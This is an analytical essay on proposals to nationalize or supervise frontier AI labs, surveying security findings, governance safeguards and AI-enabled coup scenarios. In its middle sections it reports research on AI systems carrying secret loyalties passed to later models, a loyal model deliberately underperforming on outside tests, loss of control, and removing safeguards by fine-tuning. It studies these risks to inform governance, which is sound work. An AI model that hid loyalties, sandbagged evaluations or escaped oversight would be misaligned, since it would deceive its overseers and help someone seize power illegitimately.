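Aschenbrenner argued mostly from general principles, while *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, spent 12 months studying how a national project could work. Their interviewees included special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers, and people who build data centres.

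In November 2024, former special forces operators toured a large AI data centre worth about $2 billion. One of them judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the facility's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. Many of the parts that data centres depend on come from China. A single Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. Anyone who tampered with those chips could gain deep access to the servers.

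A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws at the company to Harris and Harris. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. He said managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. Another lab was the subject of a joke among its own staff, repeated by a researcher, that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were taking everything. Researchers also said that some algorithmic ideas could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes, so physical security at data centres would not stop these ideas from leaking.

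Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because most of the sources are anonymous and the published report has long redactions. The interviews date from 2024 and early 2025, and by the researchers' own accounts security had already improved somewhat. Still, the claims are specific, and several come from people with direct experience of the systems they describe.

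It is less clear what the findings justify. Any owner could protect the data centre from the cheap attack for a few hundred thousand dollars. Staffing is a much harder problem. A senior researcher at one lab said that well over half of the research staff were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. The Chinese state puts pressure on people through relatives at home, so a secure project would have to vet researchers closely and turn some away, and it might lose people it needed. Harris and Harris expect many of the best researchers to come anyway, because those researchers see the work as a calling.

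Some lab employees wanted the government to go further. During a tour for an earlier investigation, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier research. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, said legislators would want to "shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one lab might be. He meant moving the most sensitive work out of the companies.

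Even so, Harris and Harris recommend a public-private partnership. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. If one department had to oversee it, they would choose the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear nonproliferation. Officials would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI, and the chain of command. Private investors would pay for much of the project and would want a return. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

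The developers would still have little say over what the system was for. A main objective would be "AI-powered denial capabilities" to protect the American lead, and the project would run offensive operations against rival programmes from the start. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. This version leaves little room for Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits with non-democracies, although both proposals are motivated by fear of Chinese espionage.

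### Who would give the orders

Harris and Harris are franker than Aschenbrenner about the danger of government control. They write that the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and that a political appointee with a four-year term who oversaw the project could end up with more power than any leader in history. They have no finished design to prevent this, and they say that nobody has experience designing one.

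Some proponents start from the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Major decisions would need independent approval from several leaders, each responsible for a different concern, such as strategy, security or control of the AI. Just as commanders sometimes have delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons because there may be no time to ask, cyber operators in the project could make a few narrowly defined decisions themselves. The leaders would answer to elected representatives. Overseers would talk to researchers directly, because some labs use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. Nobody would be allowed to question a highly persuasive model alone, because it might persuade them to do something they shouldn't.

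The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because the operator of a superintelligence could type almost any instruction. A launch officer has few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to fire, and codes and keys can restrict them. Harris and Harris suggest that somebody would have to validate the operator's instructions, but they leave open who would do it and how, how many people must approve a major decision, and which decisions count as major. They insist that the system be in place before anyone needs it, since a small group could otherwise corrupt the project from within.

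### The argument from legitimacy

Even if the labs had perfect security and admirable leaders, many people would still object to their control of superintelligence because nobody elected them. Democracies decided long ago that governments should command the armed forces, and Aschenbrenner says the radical proposal is to let private chief executives wield military power and trust them to be benevolent. This argument applies to founders of any character, so careful developers will find it harder to answer than any complaint about their conduct.

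On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has asked whether "a handful of billionaires" will determine humanity's future "with virtually no democratic input". Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* endorses the question but rejects his proposal for a public fund holding half the stock of the leading AI companies. In August 2026, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders called for nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them, so that the models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. Ackerman goes further and calls for expropriating the companies without waiting for the markets to reject them.

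The idea also appeals to some on the right. Trump hinted that he liked public stakes. David Sacks, formerly his administration's AI chief, opposes the senator's plan but acknowledged that it resonates even with conservatives (Fortune, 2026). He blamed this on AI executives who had talked up the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits. He has a point about the politics, because a founder who tells the public that his product could end civilisation will find it hard to explain why a private company should own it.

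Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, similarly warned his peers at a technology summit that if Silicon Valley takes everyone's office jobs and also snubs the military, the result will be nationalization. Musk called this a good point, according to Futurism. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Karp was saying "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs.

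Altman offered surprising support during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when he said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that he didn't know and that such a project did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. The journalist Casey Newton, whom Futurism quotes, believed that Altman did not want the government to nationalize the companies, "at least not right now". Altman's remark makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a government project would be illegitimate in principle, though it does not call for a takeover.

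Aschenbrenner and Ackerman agree that the founders lack a mandate but disagree about what the government should do with the power. Aschenbrenner wants to put AI at the centre of national defence, whereas Ackerman objects to the companies' ties with the security state. A law that transferred ownership to the public would satisfy neither unless it also settled who commands the system and for what purpose.

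An elected government's mandate has limits too. Voters choose a president to run a state that courts, legislators and the next election can restrain, and no electorate has yet voted to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Neither the vice president nor Congress as a whole knew about the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner suggests that key officials of The Project should need Senate confirmation. The mandate also comes only from Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity. An American government that came to dominate the world would, like a company, have no votes from everyone else. The legitimacy argument therefore supports taking the decision away from founders more strongly than it supports giving all of it to one president.

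### Seven safeguards and who could remove them

Supporters of a government project can propose rules to address the fear of abuse. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether centralising the work would be wise. Some of her proposals would need a law, while others would last only as long as the president wanted them. As a rough guide, a president can cancel whatever an executive order or internal rule created, but can only weaken a statute by denying it staff and attention.

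Information escalation is meant to get bad news to the top quickly. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, the American network for critical intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a report to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A worker who disagreed with the leadership could anonymously have a surrogate argue their case before a panel. A president could set up all of these channels and later close them, but only Congress could protect the people who use them. Current law covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for an uncertain AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably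 believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

The pause protocols would let even a junior engineer halt a training run. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the project's board would decide whether to resume. Teams would also have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training began, after its first stage, before any use inside the project, and before the model received new permissions. The president could order an immediate halt alone, but restraining a president who wants to continue would be harder. If the protocols are only internal rules, the president could rewrite them unless the board was strong enough to prevent it.

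*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of civilian experts with the power to approve or forbid the training of larger models and their use in research. The board is the only feature that the paper explicitly says should get its authority from an act of Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the appointment process from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, at most three from one party, all appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Her board would give binding orders, whereas the nuclear board can only make recommendations. A hostile president could still leave seats empty, nominate loyalists or try to dismiss members.

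Even with all its powers, this board would not resolve the developers' main concern. Hastings-Woodhouse limits it as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of the AI to the wider government. The board could stop a president from using a model that might escape control, but it would have no say if the president wanted to use a reliable model to dominate other countries. She calls the concentration of power a serious risk outside the scope of her study.

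She wants separate teams for audit and risk monitoring. The auditors would check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. The risk monitors would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage, and they would have no part in managing the project, so that they wouldn't be judging their own work. A special inspector general could lead the audit, like the one who oversaw the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Congress created that post by statute, and inspectors general can subpoena records. But a president can dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. The risk monitors would have even less protection, since a president could dissolve their team with a memo.

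A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of the model weights, or an American decision to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the people building the AI, who have a reason to exaggerate how close China is. Creating the division would require no new law, and a president could abolish it or ignore its advice. The division would also plan for an attempt by a group inside the project to seize power. That plan, which includes military intervention as a possible response, assumes the commander-in-chief is not part of the group.

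The verification project would develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but a permitted computation leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a forbidden one. Engineers would therefore try to build the checks into the chips. An existing national laboratory could host the work, perhaps together with a British programme, so Congress would mainly have to fund it. An American president could redirect the staff but could not take the technology away from other countries once they had it, which makes the project the hardest feature to undo.

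The plan for automated research would limit how much AI systems may speed up the development of their successors. If they made progress 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing the work to keep understanding it. The board would approve the limits, but they would be legally binding only if Congress had given the board authority over such uses. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so a project that obeyed all these rules would have to wait for scientific breakthroughs. Aschenbrenner and the Gladstone investigators want government command largely because they think America is in a race. A president who took over the labs for that reason would face the most pressure to drop the safeguards when they began to slow the project.

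## The case that a takeover would concentrate power dangerously

A president who dropped the safeguards on a national AI project and tried to abuse it would still need people to fire weapons, sign warrants and keep power stations running, and any of them could refuse. Amodei has warned that AI could end this dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how that might happen and argues that putting all frontier development into one project would make a coup more likely.

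### How AI could replace people who refuse orders

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so a plotter cannot find enough followers. Firepower is less of an obstacle, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter who could replace those battalions with armed robots would not need to persuade soldiers to join.

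Civilian officials can also check a government by delaying an order they think is wrong, leaking it or resigning. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, worries about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter". Barak (2026) explains in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that these AI tax officials would do none of those things if the government told them to go after its political opponents.

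Forethought is concerned with AI more capable than today's systems, which would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could also control robots. If such AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. That is equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers, though these figures depend heavily on the efficiency assumption. Running a humanoid robot costs roughly $18 an hour, and mass production might bring that below $1. But robots that match people at every task are further off and will need much more technical progress, so AI will probably replace officials and analysts before it replaces infantry.

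A leader could control this workforce by having its builders make it openly loyal to him, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. Suppose that tension with a rival power is rising and the armed forces are buying robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. In the rush, the builders train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. The robots will then carry out an illegal order in some situations, even if nobody was planning a coup when they were bought.

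An AI system could also be secretly loyal to somebody else while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought considers the head of an AI project the most likely culprit. Once AI systems have replaced most of the project's researchers, the head could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it to the next, until the military bought systems that were already compromised. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but so far the deception is crude, easy to discover and laborious to create. It would become easier to hide when few humans took part in development.

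The third danger is exclusive access, where a handful of people have far better AI than everyone else. They could use it to hack the army's robots, design and build weapons in secret, or plan a political campaign better than any opponent could. They might also hide how good their AI is by having a secretly loyal model deliberately do badly on outside tests.

### What one military project would change

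A full takeover would make it easier for a president to demand open loyalty. When a government buys AI from a company, the contract can restrict how officials use it, and Forethought counts such terms among the safeguards that a government cannot remove on its own. If the government owned the project, it would be both supplier and customer and could write its own terms. Under military oversight, a contract would still exist, but officials who can overrule the company might be able to get it rewritten.

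Secret loyalties in AI systems would be harder to find if a single project had a long lead. When several labs have similar abilities, one lab's AI can inspect another's, and systems from different labs can monitor each other in sensitive jobs. Outside auditors would understand secret loyalties far less well than the leading project. If the project audited itself, it would probably use its own AI systems, which might share the same loyalty. The armed forces and the rest of government would also depend on one supplier, so a single secret loyalty or security flaw could affect everything they used.

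Exclusive access would be close to the default in such a project. Competing labs release good models partly because they would otherwise lose customers. A government project without competitors would lack that incentive, and it would have security reasons to restrict its best systems to a few cleared officials.

Forethought illustrates the result with short stories. In one, only the president and a few other senior officials have access to the best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, he uses them to take over some of the army's robots and disable others, and imposes martial law. In another, which involves no robots, the head of state wins landslides with AI-designed messages, prosecutes opponents selectively, and carries out a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign power. He then uses emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. The second story is more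 plausible because it needs less new technology and could begin within the law. Neither story is a forecast, and Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" without giving a probability.

### One project or several

Although a single project could concentrate power, it might reduce other risks. Hadshar and Davidson compare having one project with having several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a Forethought paper they describe as a rough research note.

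Merging the labs would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow companies down without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because labs have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

Merging AI projects under the government could widen or narrow the American lead over China. Pooling all the West's chips might speed up American development, and a larger lead would give the United States more time to pause before building superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation might also slow the American project. And a government that had justified the merger as a way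 to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it might also provoke larger attacks. Hadshar and Davidson argue that better defences would keep out many of the weaker thieves, such as terrorists, but that a merger would give China, one of the most capable, a stronger motive to steal the model weights. Centralisation may therefore help least against China, the thief its supporters fear most.

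The clearest effect of a takeover would be to concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one lab and no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also be closer to the White House, because the president can pay attention to only so many projects. Everyone else would probably get worse AI, later and at a higher price. The government could reduce the damage by limiting the project to basic training and safety testing and letting private companies adapt the models and sell access. But a government monopoly could stop sharing the models, because it would not need to sell them to survive, as a company in a competitive market does.

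Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, but they are very uncertain. They say they could be wrong if it is impossible to protect several projects well enough, if governments fail to regulate a race between companies, or if someone designs better checks on a single project than any they have seen. They could also be wrong if China lacks the chips to respond, because a merger would then widen the American lead.

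They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who put it at 50 per cent, and who believed that one project would be more cautious than five, could accept all their points about power and still prefer the merger. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. Either way, a good outcome needs a competent government, whether to run one project or to regulate several.

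Keeping several labs would not spread power very widely either. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo considers a world with one to five companies, each running millions of copies of its one to three best models. He says "basically 10 minds" would then decide almost everything. Ten would still be better than one if they had different masters and could catch each other cheating, but the improvement would be much smaller than the word "competition" suggests.

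### Why rival states might attack first

Most supporters of a national project say that America must build superintelligence before China does. Two assumptions behind this argument are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they count against racing.

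The argument also suggests that a race could lead to war. To give America a decisive advantage, an AI would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so China and Russia would have good reason to see the American project as a threat to their existence. They might launch a limited attack on its data centres, with conventional weapons or hacking, rather than accept permanent helplessness. America could race without much risk of war in only three cases. In the first, its rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. In the second, America keeps the project secret, but its energy use, buildings and supply chains would be hard to hide. In the third, its rivals expect to win, but that would require a race so close that America had no time to spare for safety.

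Katzke and Futerman also argue that loss of control becomes more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. Slow progress would let other states catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability. Such a jump would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control, and a system that escaped their control would be able to defeat the world's armies.

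The argument about power at home applies even if America avoids war and keeps control of the AI system. A system powerful enough to dominate China could also be used to dominate Americans. The few people who commanded it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. A race makes this worse because the project has to work fast and in secret, which leaves the public little say in how the system is controlled.

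Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman say the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth (about 11 per cent), so a modest amount of trust would be enough.

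These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If a state valued that outcome at more than 10, it would race whatever the other side did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. The argument about power at home is meant to help keep that value low, but Katzke and Futerman treat the state as a single player, whereas the loss of democracy would fall on the citizens. A president who expected to command the system might not see the extra power as a drawback.

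*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes in more detail how rivals might respond. Its example is an American project that sends chips to a compound in the desert using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. Satellites could easily see the compound, and many of the project's researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not believe that China would wait for the project to succeed.

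They expect rivals to begin by spying on the developers' messages and devices. Hidden sabotage would come next, such as stealing the weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable enough that engineers might not realise anyone had interfered. If sabotage failed, rivals could openly attack the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

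Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists. A physical attack on a data centre is plausible, given the cheap method that former special forces operators described to Harris and Harris. It is less certain that a nuclear power would risk bombing another nuclear power's territory over a threat that had not yet appeared. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which states that were behind regularly went to war, but players in a game do not face real retaliation.

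A private lab close to superintelligence would frighten China too, so rivals might attack even without a government takeover. But if soldiers seized the lab's AI, that would suggest to rivals that the government intended to use it as a weapon, when they might otherwise have believed the company was building a product. Rivals might also want to strike before the army finished moving the system somewhere safer.

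### A secret shared by a few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the danger to begin before any formal takeover. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, he guessed that the public was learning about new capabilities three to nine months after a lab achieved them. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and an order to stop.

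In his account, the company brings the White House in by choice. If its leaders kept the president in the dark, an employee might warn him and he might shut the project down. If they told him early and asked for help with security, his first thought about that employee would be "Traitor!" A few dozen people would then have to check whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. In this route, unlike the one founders usually fear, the developer would share control with the state because both wanted secrecy, and each would help protect the other from scrutiny.

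Kokotajlo thinks such a group would most likely end up with misaligned AI that it believed was safe. Even if the AI were aligned, the group would have unprecedented power and good reasons to keep it. Its members might fear that if they gave up power, they would be put on trial for their earlier reckless decisions, and they could ask their AI how to avoid that.

He used to believe that the way to keep bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first, which is also the hope behind several leading labs. He now thinks even good people would face too much temptation. He has also changed his mind about openness, which he once feared would speed up the race. He expects China to find out in any case, since the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

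Kokotajlo's remedy is for companies to publish information about their models without publishing the weights. They would report what their best internal models can do, explain publicly why they think those models are safe, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers test them under close monitoring. A military project could hardly operate this way, because classification exists to prevent such disclosure. A takeover would therefore remove the safeguard he considers most important.

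Barak is concerned about both secrecy and competition. He is wary of any measure that reduces the number of AI providers or keeps advanced AI for a "blessed few". In one of his scenarios, the result is much the same as in a takeover, although the government doesn't seize an AI project. A terrorist group uses AI in a serious but limited attack, the government panics, and officials bar new models from general release, so only the labs and the security services use the best systems. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike.

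Barak rejects the idea that powerful models are too dangerous for the public but safe enough for the government. He argues that military work and training new models are the riskiest uses, so a model reliable enough for those should be reliable enough for a well-monitored public release. He admits that a service with a billion users faces different attacks than a closed one does. He also works for a company that earns its money from wide release, although he says his opinions are his own. His point about mistakes is still a good one, because faults in a closed system can go unnoticed for longer.

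### The founders could seize power too

Supporters of a takeover can reply that these arguments apply equally to the companies, and Forethought largely agrees. It lists the leaders of AI projects first among those most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and it describes how one might do it. In its scenario, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the factories make tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials.

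This is a serious objection to leaving a dominant lab unsupervised, but a much weaker argument for handing the lab to the army. The chief executive in the story starts without an armed force and must either build one before the state notices or build hidden loyalty into systems that the military will inspect. A head of state already commands the armed forces and has a legal reason to demand obedience from their machines. While the company and the state are separate, each can also check the other. The company can refuse certain contract terms, and the state can send inspectors, bring charges or break the company up.

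After a takeover, the government may still keep the founder to run the project. In another of Forethought's stories, the United States puts all frontier AI into "Project Prometheus" under Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As superintelligence approaches, he fears that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. The military installs them in its drones and tanks. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

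Reeves shares the careful developers' fear and uses the project's monopoly to act on it. He can succeed because the government has removed every competitor who might have found what he hid. So a takeover would give a president new opportunities to concentrate power without reliably taking them away from the developer.

### Training the AI to refuse

Machines might carry out orders that soldiers would refuse, but developers could train the machines to refuse too. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and to reject requests to insert secret loyalties. It also suggests a simpler rule that fully autonomous weapons can never fire on a country's own citizens and that only human soldiers can deal with an uprising.

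Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a published attempt to give a model such principles. It sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. The writer Doug Belshaw discusses a passage that treats the model as a conscientious objector. In his account, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier can refuse to shoot at peaceful protesters.

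That clearly covers a founder who wants to become a dictator. A government that has taken over the company is a harder case, because the constitution also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and generally puts this above Claude's other ethical principles. Anthropic sensibly argues that training is imperfect and people must be able to correct a model whose values have turned out badly. It adds that this does not mean "blind obedience", so Claude can decline to take part in something wrong, but Claude should not resist correction by "appropriately sanctioned humans". After a lawful takeover, officials would say that they were now those humans and that retraining Claude was a correction.

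*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says it is "extremely unclear" how Claude should act when the people with authority over it are illegitimate. Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Those could easily include a model for military use, where refusals would matter most.

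Barak thinks relying on a model's character to prevent a seizure of power is "doomed to fail". A human official can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news, but a model in a classified facility sees only what its operators show it, so it may not know that its task is part of a plot. Commanders also want systems that follow predictable rules, and Barak expects strong pressure to give classified users models that refuse less. He also does not want an AI that leaks secrets when it disapproves of the government, because he considers it undemocratic for AI companies to give their models that power.

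His objections are strongest against a model that would actively resist. Refusing an order to shoot at a crowd requires much less knowledge of the situation. Even so, "follow the law" gives poor guidance in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. A leader could also have a capable AI adviser write a legal justification designed to persuade the military's systems.

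Even a model that refused at the right moments could be changed by whoever has its weights. They could fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples until it behaves differently. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards. A government that obtained the weights lawfully could do the same. Forethought notes that employees at AI projects already have access to "helpful-only" models with few safeguards, so the government might find a compliant version on the company's servers and not need to retrain one.

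Changing the written rules would be easier still. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the US Constitution is powerful partly because it is hard to amend. He thinks it is obviously too early to make Anthropic's document equally hard to change, since its authors still have a lot to learn. He is probably right, but a document that is easy to amend would do little to stop a new owner from rewriting it.

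Forethought suggests that developers take a digital fingerprint of the weights after training and store copies in several safe places, so that people can later check for tampering. For the military, it suggests dividing command of autonomous weapons among many officers, or requiring several people to approve a large operation, perhaps with a court able to veto it. It also recommends off switches that work independently of the AI's judgment. However, a fingerprint only reveals a change, and the other measures work only if the president cannot dismiss everyone involved.

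Barak would rather give powerful AI to the people who oversee the government, including the press and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor could read every document in a classified programme, and its operators could then erase its memory, so it would be safer to trust with secrets than a human inspector. Congress and the courts would still need monitors from a supplier that the president did not control, and a single national project would leave them without such a supplier.

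For now, retraining a frontier model takes skilled engineers, who can refuse to do it or tell others what they have been asked to do. That protection would disappear once AI systems could do the retraining themselves. The prospect of AI that can do its researchers' work would also be officials' reason for wanting to take over the lab.

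## The case that governments will supervise companies without seizing them

A government that fears a lab, or depends on one, has many options short of seizing it. It can test the lab's models before release, put conditions in its contracts, vet its staff, restrict its customers or buy some of its shares. This growing state control over a lab that stays in private hands is usually called soft nationalization. In mid-2026 The Cairo Review judged that it was already under way in the United States, and that outright nationalization remained an option in a crisis.

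On this view, the founders keep their shares and their jobs but could lose the power to refuse government demands. Supervision takes little from them if it only gives officials more information about the lab, but a great deal if it lets officials overrule the lab's decisions.

### Why a state might not want to own a lab

The term entered the debate in 2024, when a group of policy researchers used it to argue against Aschenbrenner's picture of one national project. They thought the Manhattan Project was a poor guide because no government had ever nationalized an industry like frontier AI. By their count, the industry had attracted more than $1 trillion of private money and involved tens of thousands of people, and it already had effects across the economy.

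The price of a takeover would be an obstacle. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion at the time, and they had built their long-term plans around AI, so a government could not easily separate the AI lab from the rest of the company. Nvidia, which made about 80 per cent of AI chips, was worth $3 trillion, or nearly two years of US federal discretionary spending. American politics would also be an obstacle, because the federal government has tended to move work from public agencies to private firms since the 1980s, and officials commonly credit competition for the country's lead.

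A better argument is that officials may not need ownership to get the control they want. They mainly want a say over cyberweapons, weapons design and China's access to the technology, and care much less about how a bank uses a chatbot. If contracts and security rules can give them that say, owning the company would add little and would bring lawsuits and a payroll.

The same researchers listed thirteen groups of measures, which they called policy levers. Three concern management and could let officials monitor a lab's daily work, help run the lab, or tie its research to government projects. Four limit operations through controls on large training runs, customers, permitted uses and computing power. Another four cover security through staff vetting, classification of research, cyber defences and containment of dangerous models. The two financial levers are shareholdings and special taxes or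 profit rules.

Each lever ranges from ordinary regulation to something close to ownership. With staff, for instance, a government could begin by limiting what researchers may disclose, then stop them from working for rival countries, and in an extreme case require them to work for the state. A lab whose researchers were all under that last requirement would still formally be a private company.

Three invented scenarios show how the levers might combine. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of leading researchers with salaries of tens of millions of dollars, and Washington responds with fairly light measures. In late 2029, American spies discover Chinese drone swarms that can fight without human help, and the government draws the labs into defence work. In 2035, a biotech start-up finds that its method for modelling vaccines can also design viruses aimed at particular ethnic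 groups, and the government takes over the start-up completely and bans private research of that kind.

In these stories, the state seizes a company that is small, dangerous and of little importance to the economy. Size may therefore protect Google's lab more than it protects OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no trillion-dollar parent company to help them resist a takeover politically, although both have grown enormously since 2024.

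Critics replied that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as a normal industry. A government that believed a lab was about to build superintelligence would find the money and deal with the legal problems afterwards. The researchers partly accepted this, but answered that politicians would probably need three to five years to become as worried as people in the field, and that officials would try many of the milder measures in the meantime. How well those measures worked would help determine whether the government went further. The argument therefore gives stronger grounds for expecting milder measures first than for expecting governments to stop there.

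### Whether AI is more like electricity or enriched uranium

Another critic of Aschenbrenner, also writing in 2024, accepted nearly all his premises, including that AGI is coming and that armies will find it essential. But the critic argued that the same premises fit electricity, which spread quickly, gave enormous advantages to those who had it, and is relied on by every tank and missile factory, yet nobody set up a Manhattan Project for it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet also stayed mostly in private hands, with the armed forces as one customer among many.

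Governments usually protect military secrets at the end of the production process. A B-2 bomber needs jet engines and a lot of electricity, but a rival who has both still can't build one without the blueprints and the right engineers, so the early steps can stay open. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their production.

The critic used Aschenbrenner's own evidence to place AI in the first category. Aschenbrenner had described raw models as "hobbled" until engineers add software that lets them act. On a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent alone and 14 to 23 per cent with such software. If the software added last is what makes a model useful, an army can buy raw models the way it buys electricity and keep its secret plans and data to itself.

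A reader objected that keeping the last step secret protects a technology only if that step is hard. In AI, the last step is writing the software around the model, which a handful of engineers can do in a few months. The hard part is getting the chips and completing the enormous training run, which produces a file that a spy could copy. In that respect, the model is more like enriched uranium than electricity.

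Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and the US government now wants to measure that ability in models before their developers release them. Officials evidently regard the model itself as sensitive. But so far they have responded by supervising companies, through tests and restrictions on access, and have left the data centres with their owners.

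### Three stages and four triggers

The Cairo Review expects Washington to tighten control in three stages. The first is visibility, in which companies report incidents to officials, disclose their large computing clusters, submit models for evaluation and meet security requirements. The second is conditional permission, in which the government gets access to important training runs, has a say in whether companies may release high-risk models, and can restrict who uses them and whether the weights are published. In the third, operational integration, labs develop classified models in secure facilities, depend on defence contracts, get priority for chips and power, and let the state direct some of their capacity. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if all three stages disappoint the government, or if there is a crisis.

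Developers could lose most of what matters to them before the last stage on that list. At the second stage, they lose the final say on release. At the third, officials allocate a lab's computing power and so partly decide what its systems work on.

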